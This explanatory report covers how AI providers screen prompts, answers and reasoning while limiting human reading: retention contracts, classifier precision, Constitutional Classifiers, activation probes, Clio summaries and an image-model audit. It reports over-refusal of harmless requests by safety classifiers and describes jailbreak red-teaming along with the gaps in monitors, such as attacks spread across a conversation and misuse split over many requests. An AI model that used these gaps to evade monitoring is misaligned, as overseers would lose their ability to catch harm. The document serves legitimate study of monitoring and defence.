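# Monitoring AI outputs and reasoning with and without reading the content

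## What screening, reading and content-blind mean

Companies that offer AI models as a service screen prompts (what a user sends), answers and the working text that some models write before answering. They look for such things as weapons instructions, preparations for a cyberattack and sexual images of children. Much of this text is confidential. Hospitals, banks and law firms send patient notes, trading plans and client files to AI models, and contracts and laws limit who may read this material. Several providers have therefore built checks that they say work without anyone reading the content.

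In content-blind monitoring, the overseer never sees the text. The term is vague unless one specifies whether the overseer is a person on the provider's staff, the provider as a company, or the provider's software. A system can be content-blind in the sense that no staff member sees the text, while its software processes every word.

### The path of one request

Suppose a chemical manufacturer in Germany has built an internal assistant on an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts. An employee pastes in a safety report on a toxic solvent and asks for a summary. The text leaves the company through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) and reaches Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI models. In its data-privacy documentation for Foundry, Microsoft commits to processing prompts and answers within the geography the customer chooses, unless the customer picks a setting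 that allows processing anywhere in the European Union or anywhere in the world where the model runs. Stored data stays in the chosen geography under every setting. OpenAI does not receive the text.

Two separate checks then apply. While the model generates its answer, filters score the prompt and the answer for harmful content and block whatever scores above a set threshold. Neither the model nor the filters store the text. Abuse monitoring runs alongside the filters and searches a customer's traffic for recurring signs of misuse. If it finds any, it may select a sample of prompts and answers for review. By default, software, including AI models, reviews the sample without Microsoft storing the text. If human review is necessary, Microsoft stores the text for the reviewers. Authorised employees can retrieve only exchanges that the system has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern.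 They retrieve these one at a time, after a manager approves.

So a Microsoft employee could see the solvent report, although ordinarily no person does. The manufacturer can apply for what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, the storage and human review stop, but the automated review may continue.

OpenAI keeps more data if the manufacturer sends the same request to it directly. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. The logs may contain the prompt and the answer. Authorised employees can access such data if they need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance, and so can specialised contractors, according to an OpenAI statement captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms.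 Some features also store text for the customer's own use. The Responses API, one of OpenAI's main interfaces for requests, does so for 30 days unless the customer turns storage off.

### Four meanings of "nobody reads it"

A salesperson could tell the manufacturer that nobody reads its data under several of these arrangements and mean something different each time. Four questions bring out the difference:

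1. Does the check take in the text, or only metadata?
2. Does the check pass on any text, or only a label?
3. Can anyone on the provider's staff open the text?
4. Does the provider store the text, and if so where and for how long?

Metadata are facts about an exchange other than its text, such as the account, time, length and volume. A check confined to metadata can pick out an account that sent 50 requests yesterday and 60,000 today. It cannot tell a bulk translation job from an attack, or a single dangerous question from a harmless one of the same length. OpenAI's documentation uses the word more broadly and counts classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content. But a record that an account's prompt scored high for chemical weapons at 10:14 on Tuesday reveals something about what the prompt contained, and the manufacturer might reasonably care about that record as much as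 about the prompt.

In automated-only review, software processes the full text and passes on only a label or score, and no employee of the provider sees the text. In human review, a person reads the prompt, answer or reasoning. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a September 2026 article on the two companies' plans, points out that a promise that employees cannot see the data does not rule out access by the company's systems, and that software has to unlock data before scanning it.

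Staff access comes in degrees too. Microsoft requires a manager to approve each time staff view content, but the company can change that rule. Encryption is harder to bypass when staff do not hold the keys. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues that technical barriers give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that outsiders can audit those guarantees. Tetali works on such barriers and so has a professional stake in them, but his argument seems broadly right.

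Storing text matters even if no employee reads it, because thieves can steal it and courts can demand it. According to the September article, a court in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company in 2025 to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including logs that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their text.

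The table sets out how five documented arrangements for text answer the four questions.

| Arrangement | What the check takes in | What the check passes on | Staff access to text | Text in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, default | Full text | Flags, and sometimes a sample of text | Authorised employees, for flagged exchanges and suspicious patterns | Samples for human review |
| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring | Full text | Signs of severe or recurring abuse | None for abuse review | None for abuse review |
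| OpenAI, default | Full text | Classifier outputs, logged with the text | Authorised employees and contractors | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Full text | Safety signals | None in the ordinary case | None in abuse logs |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | Full text | Classifier results | Possible for flagged text | None by default; flagged text up to 2 years |

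In all five cases, the check takes in the same input. The cases differ in what happens afterwards, which is what the companies' privacy promises apply to.

### The tools and the contract terms

A classifier is a model that scores how well a text or image fits a category, such as weapons instructions. Its developers train it on labelled examples and choose the score above which it flags the content. Because it generalises from those examples, it can catch wording that doesn't appear in them, but it also makes mistakes.

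Hash matching compares a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, with a list of hashes of known illegal files. Software computes the hash from the whole file, but a person who has only the hash cannot reconstruct the file. The method recognises copies of files already on the list, and some kinds of hash also recognise copies that have been resized or recompressed. It cannot detect illegal files that are not on the list. American courts have had to decide whether opening a file after a match counts as a search.

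Some checks use a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text, so no one has to read the words for it to work. But the activations are computed from the words, so a probe that detects talk of explosives still extracts information about the content.

Chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer or action. A monitor can search this text for signs of a harmful plan that the final answer does not show. The chain of thought often repeats or paraphrases the user's prompt, and when it does, any limit on reading the prompt has to cover it too.

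Confidential computing protects data during processing, which ordinary encryption does not. OpenAI encrypts business data in storage and in transit, as is standard, but a model has to compute on readable data, so the text is normally unencrypted in the machine's memory during processing. Confidential computing processes the data in isolated hardware that the machine's operator cannot look into and that can prove which code it runs. OpenAI began a closed trial of the technique in November 2026 under the name Private Inference, and iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) compares it to the way Apple handles Siri requests in the cloud.

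Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines it as not storing them at rest once the system has returned its response. The term governs only storage, so the provider's software still has the full text during processing.

ZDR also has more exceptions than its name suggests. Under the September 2026 version of its terms, Anthropic may keep text for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers after the text itself is deleted. ZDR does not cover features that need storage. Batch jobs, for example, are kept for 29 days, and a ZDR customer who submits one gets no error message, because Anthropic treats using such a feature as a choice to step outside the contract. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual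 abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, regardless of the customer's contract. It may also hold encrypted by-products of a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours so that the model does not have to process the same passage twice. Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, have a separate 30-day retention rule, which customers can now meet by keeping the text in their own cloud accounts (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Bloomberg, November 2026).

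### Why most flags are false

Three numbers describe how accurate a check is. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, and it depends on the other two and on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

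In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1 in 100,000, or 100, are harmful. A classifier with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of only 0.1% flags 95 of the harmful exchanges and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Of the roughly 10,095 flags, 95 are correct, so precision is about 0.9%.

Better recall would barely improve precision, which would still be only about 1% if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise precision to almost 9%. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000. The base rate matters just as much. If the provider ran the original classifier only on accounts where 1 exchange in 1,000 was harmful, nearly half of the flags would be correct. This is one reason to combine a text classifier with metadata,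 which can narrow the set of exchanges before the classifier checks any text.

Whether a precision of 0.9% is acceptable depends on what the provider does after a flag. Withholding one answer briefly annoys the user, and the employee with the solvent report can rephrase. Suspending a company's account or calling the police is more serious, and a provider that did so at every flag would act against about 105 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. If it ignored the flags, it would fail to act on the 95 harmful exchanges. A person or another system therefore has to sort them. At two minutes each, a day's flags take about 336 hours to sort, which is a full working day for 42 people.

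A second classifier can do part of the sorting. If it had the same error rates and ran only on the 10,095 flags, it would leave about 90 true ones and 10 false ones, a precision of 90%. That calculation assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but they will often make the same ones. A solvent report that scores high on the first because it lists lethal doses will probably score high on the second for the same reason.

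A person who opens the report can tell in seconds whether the flag is right. OpenAI gives the same reason for human review of flagged conversations that may point to violence, saying that automated systems can pick up a signal of concern and still miss intent or nuance. If the contract rules out human review, the provider has only the label, the account and the time, and can't tell a false flag from a true one. It can act on the label anyway, run more software, or turn to the customer. Microsoft's terms for modified abuse monitoring combine these options. If automated review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access, and it may ask the customer to switch human review back on to lower the risk of further restrictions. Anthropic's new system for Fable and Mythos leaves the judgement with the customer, who can open the text when Anthropic cannot.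 That works well if an outsider has stolen the customer's password, but rather badly if the customer is the one misbehaving. Appeals are also difficult because whoever hears one must compare the label with the text, and Tetali lists them among the unsolved problems of such designs.

### Privacy, oversight and accuracy

Designers of these systems trade off privacy, oversight and accuracy. Privacy is the customer's interest in keeping others from reading the text. Oversight is the provider's ability to catch harm and act on it. Accuracy is how often the check is right.

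Deleting the text immediately protects privacy but weakens oversight. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while its existing checks for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction alone. An attacker who rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through is easy to spot, but only if the system keeps some record of the attempts. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which began rolling out in September 2026, is meant to detect such patterns without giving staff access to the text.

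A less obvious drawback of not reading content is that the classifier's accuracy becomes harder to measure. A provider learns its false-positive rate when people open flagged exchanges and find them harmless. Recall is harder to measure, because a harmful exchange that the classifier missed produces no flag, and someone has to search unflagged text to find it. A provider that has promised never to open its customers' text must estimate both rates on other material, such as test prompts written by its staff or traffic from customers who permit review. It then has to assume that a false-positive rate of, say, 0.1% on that material also holds for a chemical manufacturer, whose employees write about toxic substances all day.

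## Automated checks on each exchange and on a model's internal state

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block prompts and answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on text that no customer wrote. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built and tested them.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

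The constitution in the name is a list of plain-language rules for which topics are permitted and which are restricted. The list for chemical weapons, for instance, permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and restricts advice on purifying controlled substances. A language model without safety training writes prompts on the listed topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates, rewords and disguises these examples so the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in different forms. Outside contractors supply more harmless text. To cover a new danger, Anthropic adds it to the list and generates more examples.

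Anthropic uses this material to train two language models as classifiers. One scores the prompt before the main model answers, and the other scores the answer as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Users don't have to wait for a check on the finished answer, but any text shown before the cutoff stays on their screen.

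Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. They used HackerOne, a platform that pays people for finding security flaws, to invite 405 outsiders to break the first, a prototype. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model past its safeguards on most questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours and submitting 113 reports. No jailbreak they reported drew answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the chat service for Anthropic's Claude models, which made it unusable as a product.

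The second version covered only chemical weapons and had a longer list of permitted topics. This time the attacks came from an automated test set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the training examples. The system blocked about 95% of them, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

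So the evidence from human attackers and the evidence of few refusals came from different systems. Even at the low figure, a provider with 10 million exchanges a day would refuse about 38,000 more of them. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, which makes a refusal more likely for the employee with the solvent report.

### The nuclear classifier

For nuclear weapons, the rules were hard to write because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, knew which questions should cause alarm but could not share classified information. Anthropic had the conversations but had to protect its users' data.

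Anthropic and the NNSA had worked together since April 2024, when NNSA staff began testing whether Claude would give away dangerous nuclear information. The staff worked in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of tests, the agency gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that separate possible weapons work from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list so that people outside the classified system could see it.

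Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the company generated more than 300 prompts instead of taking them from users, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the test. Neither side had to show the other its confidential material.

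The classifier flagged 94.8% of the weapons prompts and none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct, so about 73% of the prompts must have concerned weapons. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with a true false-positive rate of almost 4% could still flag none of them. In real traffic, very few prompts concern weapons. The test therefore gives a fair idea of recall on clear cases but little idea of how many false flags to expect.

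Anthropic had put the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic by August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is mildly encouraging, although their prompts were deliberately alarming. Anthropic's account includes no error rates for live traffic.

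### How a probe works

Running a second language model on every exchange takes a lot of compute. One early alternative used scores that the main model already computes. Before a model writes the first token of its answer, it scores every token in its vocabulary for how well that token would fit. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) showed that "Sorry" and "Cannot" score higher after a toxic prompt than after a harmless one, even when the model goes on to comply. The paper's detector, MULI, multiplies each token's score by a learned weight and adds up the results.

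MULI caught 42.5% of the toxic prompts in a public chat dataset, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard, a separate moderation model, caught 5.3%. The dataset had 4,721 harmless prompts, so 0.1% is about five prompts, and a few borderline ones could shift the result. MULI's performance also depended heavily on its training data. On a second set of prompts, it caught 67% when Hu and colleagues trained it on similar material, but only 31% when they trained it on the first set.

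MULI uses only the scores at the very end of the model's computation, whereas a probe uses the activations further inside. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain how Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers took prompts with known labels, attack or harmless, and ran them through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. For every token they recorded the activations at one layer in the middle of the model, a long list of numbers x. The simplest probe has a matching list of weights w and a constant b, and computes

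score = σ(average over all tokens of (w · x) + b)

Here w · x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until attack prompts score close to 1 and harmless prompts close to 0. The probe outputs only that score, so someone who sees it cannot tell which words raised it.

Averaging works badly on long prompts because one dangerous sentence among several hundred thousand words barely changes the average. Kramár and colleagues instead selected a probe that computes weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was told to read and classify each prompt.

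| Error on test prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | Selected probe | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Attacks in short prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |

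On a combined error measure that penalises false flags on ordinary prompts most heavily, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. The cascade had a slightly lower error than Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

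Even a false-positive rate of 0.7% would give a provider with 10 million exchanges a day about 70,000 false flags daily. The true number would probably be lower, because the test prompts all concerned coding and so were closer to hacking than most of what people type. But a provider could hardly use such a probe alone for anything beyond triggering a second check. The study covered only prompts and only cyberattacks, and its figures come from test sets, not from the probes that Google later put into Gemini products.

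Google also drew some of its harmless training examples from user traffic, after removing personal information. So a probe may check a customer's exchange without anyone reading it, but still rely for its accuracy on text that earlier customers wrote.

### Anthropic's second generation

Anthropic added a probe to its own system at about the same time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the redesign. An answer can look harmless on its own but be dangerous as a reply to a particular question, so the researchers first replaced the two separate classifiers with one exchange classifier that scores the answer together with the prompt. Human testers found 2 serious flaws in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The new classifier cost 50% more to run, and the researchers used the probe to reduce that cost.

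Their probe uses activations from all the model's layers to score every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may therefore open with the same harmless paragraph and have opposite labels because only one turns dangerous later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead make errors count most where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger a flag.

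In the finished system, the probe runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. No second language model processes the text of the remaining exchanges.

Anthropic tested the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without affecting users' answers. The system flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier. Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious flaw but no universal jailbreak. The evidence is considerably stronger than in 2025 because this time the refusal and red-teaming figures come from the same system.

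Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. In their own comparison, an updated version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and a two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the final system. The probe's main benefit was cutting the cost of the two-stage system by a factor of eight.

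Flagging 0.05% of 10 million daily exchanges produces 5,000 flags a day. If 100 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, precision would be at most 2%.

The probe is also less likely than a second text classifier to repeat the first classifier's mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, two text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with a text classifier's. Averaging the probe with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two text classifiers, and used less compute. This helps less with the solvent report, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

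Skilled attackers can still defeat such checks, as experts working outside the bounty programme did with an earlier two-stage version. Anthropic therefore also runs more powerful classifiers afterwards to look for attempted jailbreaks. It exempts some users from the blocking. Its 30-day retention rule is aimed at misuse spread over many requests, which a check that scores one exchange at a time can miss.

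### Specialised classifiers and general models

Monitors are hard to compare across these studies because each study used its own model and test prompts. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested four probes and two specialised text monitors on the same answers from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1. The text monitors scored 0.995 and 0.996, and the probes scored between 0.965 and 0.982.

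The gap between text monitors and probes is small in those numbers but wider at the low false-positive rates that a provider needs. Guan and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of harmless answers in one batch, then applied it to another. The best text monitor by this test caught 92.8% of harmful answers and flagged 0.2% of harmless ones. The probe with the highest AUROC caught 89.6% and flagged 3.9%, almost four times its target. A provider that never looks at customers' text would not notice that the false-positive rate had risen.

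Probes did better at catching harm while an answer was still being written. One caught 91.3% of harmful answers, typically about a seventh of the way through, and flagged 1.7% of harmless ones. Qwen3Guard, a monitor designed for this purpose, caught slightly more harmful answers and caught them earlier, but it flagged 5.8% of harmless ones.

Another option is to ask a general language model whether a prompt is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compares this with specialised products on sale or freely available in early 2025. The general models did better, although their instruction was little more than "Classify the following prompt as harmful or benign." Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded questions in some of the most dangerous categories. Some products had learned to recognise the style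 of known jailbreaks, and flagged any prompt written that way, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

Specialised training can still improve a monitor. CeSIA could not test Constitutional Classifiers, which are not publicly available, but Sharma and colleagues compared them with general Claude models given only instructions or examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less. They are general language models with additional training, unlike most of the products that failed in CeSIA's test. A monitor seems to need to be built on a capable language model, and specialised training then makes it cheaper and more precise.

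The main objection to using a general model without that training is cost, because a model that checks its own traffic roughly doubles the computing bill. CeSIA replies that critical uses justify the expense, which may be true for a bank's internal assistant but is less convincing for a free chatbot with millions of users. A cascade avoids most of the expense, since the expensive model then checks only the few exchanges that a probe can't settle.

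### Does a probe read?

The manufacturer's lawyer might ask whether running a probe counts as reading the solvent report. The probe works on activations that the model computes from the report's words, but that doesn't establish how much of the words' meaning the probe uses.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on a model's activations to predict whether a user's hint, or an instruction planted in a document, had changed the model's answer. They trained other monitors for the same task on activations from a rerun, in which the model processed the same exchange in a different format, for example packed into a single message. If the monitors relied on traces that only the original run left behind, those trained on the rerun should have performed much worse.

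It made hardly any difference. On the task with users' hints, the monitors given the original activations had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the model, and the best of the other monitors scored at most 0.014 lower. Even when another model had reworded the prompts, AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.91. Most of the information the monitors used could therefore be recovered from the content of the exchange. Oldfield and colleagues used larger monitors than the probes described above and did not test them on detecting dangerous requests, so the result applies to those probes only by analogy, but it suggests that a probe works largely by extracting meaning from the text.

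*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies (2026)* points out that a near-perfect AUROC of 0.998 does not necessarily mean that a monitor identifies malicious content. A probe for chemical weapons might have learned to respond to toxicology vocabulary, and it would then flag the solvent report even though the report is about worker safety.

A probe seems to read the content, though narrowly. It processes the meaning but outputs only a score, which makes it a form of automated-only review. The customer's exposure depends on what else the provider does with the activations. A provider could use the same activations to detect both explosives and merger plans, and the customer would see no difference. Researchers are also training models to describe activations in ordinary language. Stored activations therefore deserve the same protection as the text they came from. Probes may become more important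 if reasoning models stop writing a legible chain of thought that monitors can search.

### Testing an image model without making images

In one case, researchers had to use internal activations because the law forbade them to produce the content they were testing for. People adapt open image models to make sexual images of children. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, received more than 1.5 million reports of AI-generated material in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Auditors usually find out what a model can do by prompting it and looking at the result, but in the United States generating this material is a crime whatever the purpose.

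Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes an alternative that MIT researchers developed with Thorn, a child-safety charity. The method concerns LoRA adaptors, small sets of changes that specialise an existing model for a particular kind of image. Thousands of model variations appear online every month, most for innocent purposes such as imitating a watercolour style.

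The researchers feed random numbers into a model with the adaptor attached. They record how the adaptor changes the model's internal computation at several points and average the changes into a summary. They stop the model before it finishes, so it never produces an image. The summaries for adaptors that produce abuse imagery differ from those for other adaptors, and the researchers use this difference to classify new adaptors.

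They tested the method on variations of three types of model, using adaptors already known to produce abuse imagery, other harmful images or safe content. The method correctly identified every adaptor for abuse imagery. A website that hosts models could run the test on each upload and reject those that fail, without any employee having to see the images.

The audit is more strictly content-blind than any probe on a chatbot. A probe uses activations produced by a customer's words, while the audit starts from random numbers, so there is no prompt or picture for anyone to read. This works because the audit tests what a model can do. A host can't learn from it whether anyone has used the model, or for what.

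The perfect score should be treated with some caution. The researchers plan to test a larger set of models, and even a small false-positive rate would cause a site that receives thousands of adaptors a month to remove many harmless ones. The method also relied on adaptors whose purpose someone had already identified by other means. It covers only adaptors, and the researchers do not yet know whether it works on a base model that can produce such images without being adapted.

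## Summaries instead of conversations: Anthropic's Clio

Classifiers and probes detect dangers that someone has defined in advance. They reveal little about what people use a model for, or about misuse that nobody has anticipated. A provider could learn this by having staff read a large sample of conversations, but that would expose what people tell chatbots about their health, debts and employers. Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") is Anthropic's attempt to learn the same things without staff reading the conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, software sorts the summaries into groups, and analysts see only descriptions of the groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's design and testing. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

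### One conversation through the pipeline

Suppose an employee of the chemical manufacturer uses Claude at home on her own free account. She writes that she is 34, works with a toxic solvent at a plant she names, and has had headaches for a month. She asks whether the solvent could be the cause and wants help writing to her works council. Anthropic then draws her conversation in a random sample for research.

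First, Claude answers a fixed set of questions about the conversation, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The 2024 version used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model. The instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid proper nouns and personal information such as names, locations and phone numbers. For example, Claude might write that the user wanted to know whether workplace solvent exposure could cause headaches, and wanted help with a letter about it.

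Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then divides the summaries into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The employee's summary ends up in a group with other questions about hazards at work. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because abusers could use them to learn how much coordinated activity could escape notice.

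For each group, a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gets 50 random summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a short title and two sentences that distinguish the group, again without private details. The employee's group might be titled "Advise on symptoms linked to workplace chemicals."

Software drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. If only the employee and two colleagues had asked about solvents, and their summaries formed their own group, no analyst would see that group. Claude then arranges the remaining groups under broader headings, such as health advice.

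Claude also checks the descriptions for identifying details, scoring each from 1 (identifies an individual or a very small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A description needs at least a 3 to pass, which means its details narrow the possibilities to no fewer than a few thousand people. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio stretches the idea of automated-only review, because the software passes on sentences, and a sentence can reveal much more than a score.

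### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages, then checked whether Clio could recover the topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set, which covered the material a safety team cares about most, such as drug manufacturing and dangerous medical procedures. The researchers attributed the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to engage with such material, which probably also made the test conversations worse. The test may also have been easier than real traffic, since Claude both wrote and summarised the conversations.

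To check Clio's summaries of real traffic, Anthropic staff had to read 200 conversations, half of them chosen because safety systems had flagged them, and compare each with its summary. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some topics out.

In the privacy test, Claude scored 5,000 real conversations on the audit scale at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. After the first summaries, about 1.5% did, and none of the group descriptions scored below 4. In a separate test on 1,237 descriptions, about half with fictional private details added, Claude judged 98% of them correctly.

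Finding no leaks in this test is limited evidence that the protections work. If groups averaged 100 conversations, as the paper assumes in its cost estimate, the test scored only about 50 descriptions. Even if one description in 50 leaked private information, a test of that size would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. The test and the protections also both relied on a model's judgement of what counts as private.

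### Finding abuse

Anthropic runs a different version of Clio for safety work, without some of these protections.

| | Research | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups | Dropped | Kept |
| Audit of descriptions | Yes | No |
| Link to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and sometimes the public | A few authorised staff |
| Business customers | Excluded from published studies | Some API traffic, but not trusted customers with zero data retention |

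The link to accounts lets staff act on what they find. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Conversations in another group used versions of the same complex prompt for sexual role-play. A filter for fixed strings of text would have missed several of these attempts because the wording varied. Designated staff could open flagged conversations to investigate, and Anthropic took no automatic action based on a group alone.

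Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its safety classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly matched, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, one of them was probably wrong. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with questions about security, and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation.

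This partly solves the problem of measuring recall without opening unflagged text. But it only compares one model's judgement with another's, so it doesn't reveal harm that both models miss.

Clio is poorly suited to finding one dangerous person, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. In research runs, the minimum group size hides such a person by design. Safety runs drop the minimum, but a lone request for help with a pathogen may still end up in a group of, say, 1,000 ordinary biology questions. The model that writes the group's description is given only 50 of its conversation summaries, so there is about a 5% chance that the dangerous one is included, and the model is instructed to describe what most of the group has in common. Claude's concern rating could still flag the conversation, but Clio would then be working as an ordinary classifier and would raise the same kind of false alarms.

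### Opening the data to outsiders

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation non-profit METR, design their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May, and the researchers received only descriptions and counts for groups of conversations. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

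A badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading groups, and Anthropic (2026) concedes that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The partners therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked there still failed on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Descriptions can also exaggerate harm. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", partly because the prompts favour groups that clearly describe harm. Anthropic advises against using these groups to estimate how common a harm is.

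Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify users. They identified no users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will make rare behaviour even harder to see. It also accepts that readers can sometimes work out a suppressed number. For example, if 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must be high.

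Anthropic has since found a use for summaries of one person's activity. It may combine participants' answers in its research interviews with what it calls privacy-preserving summaries of their own Claude use. Such a summary can leave out names, but it can't protect a participant by grouping their activity with other people's.

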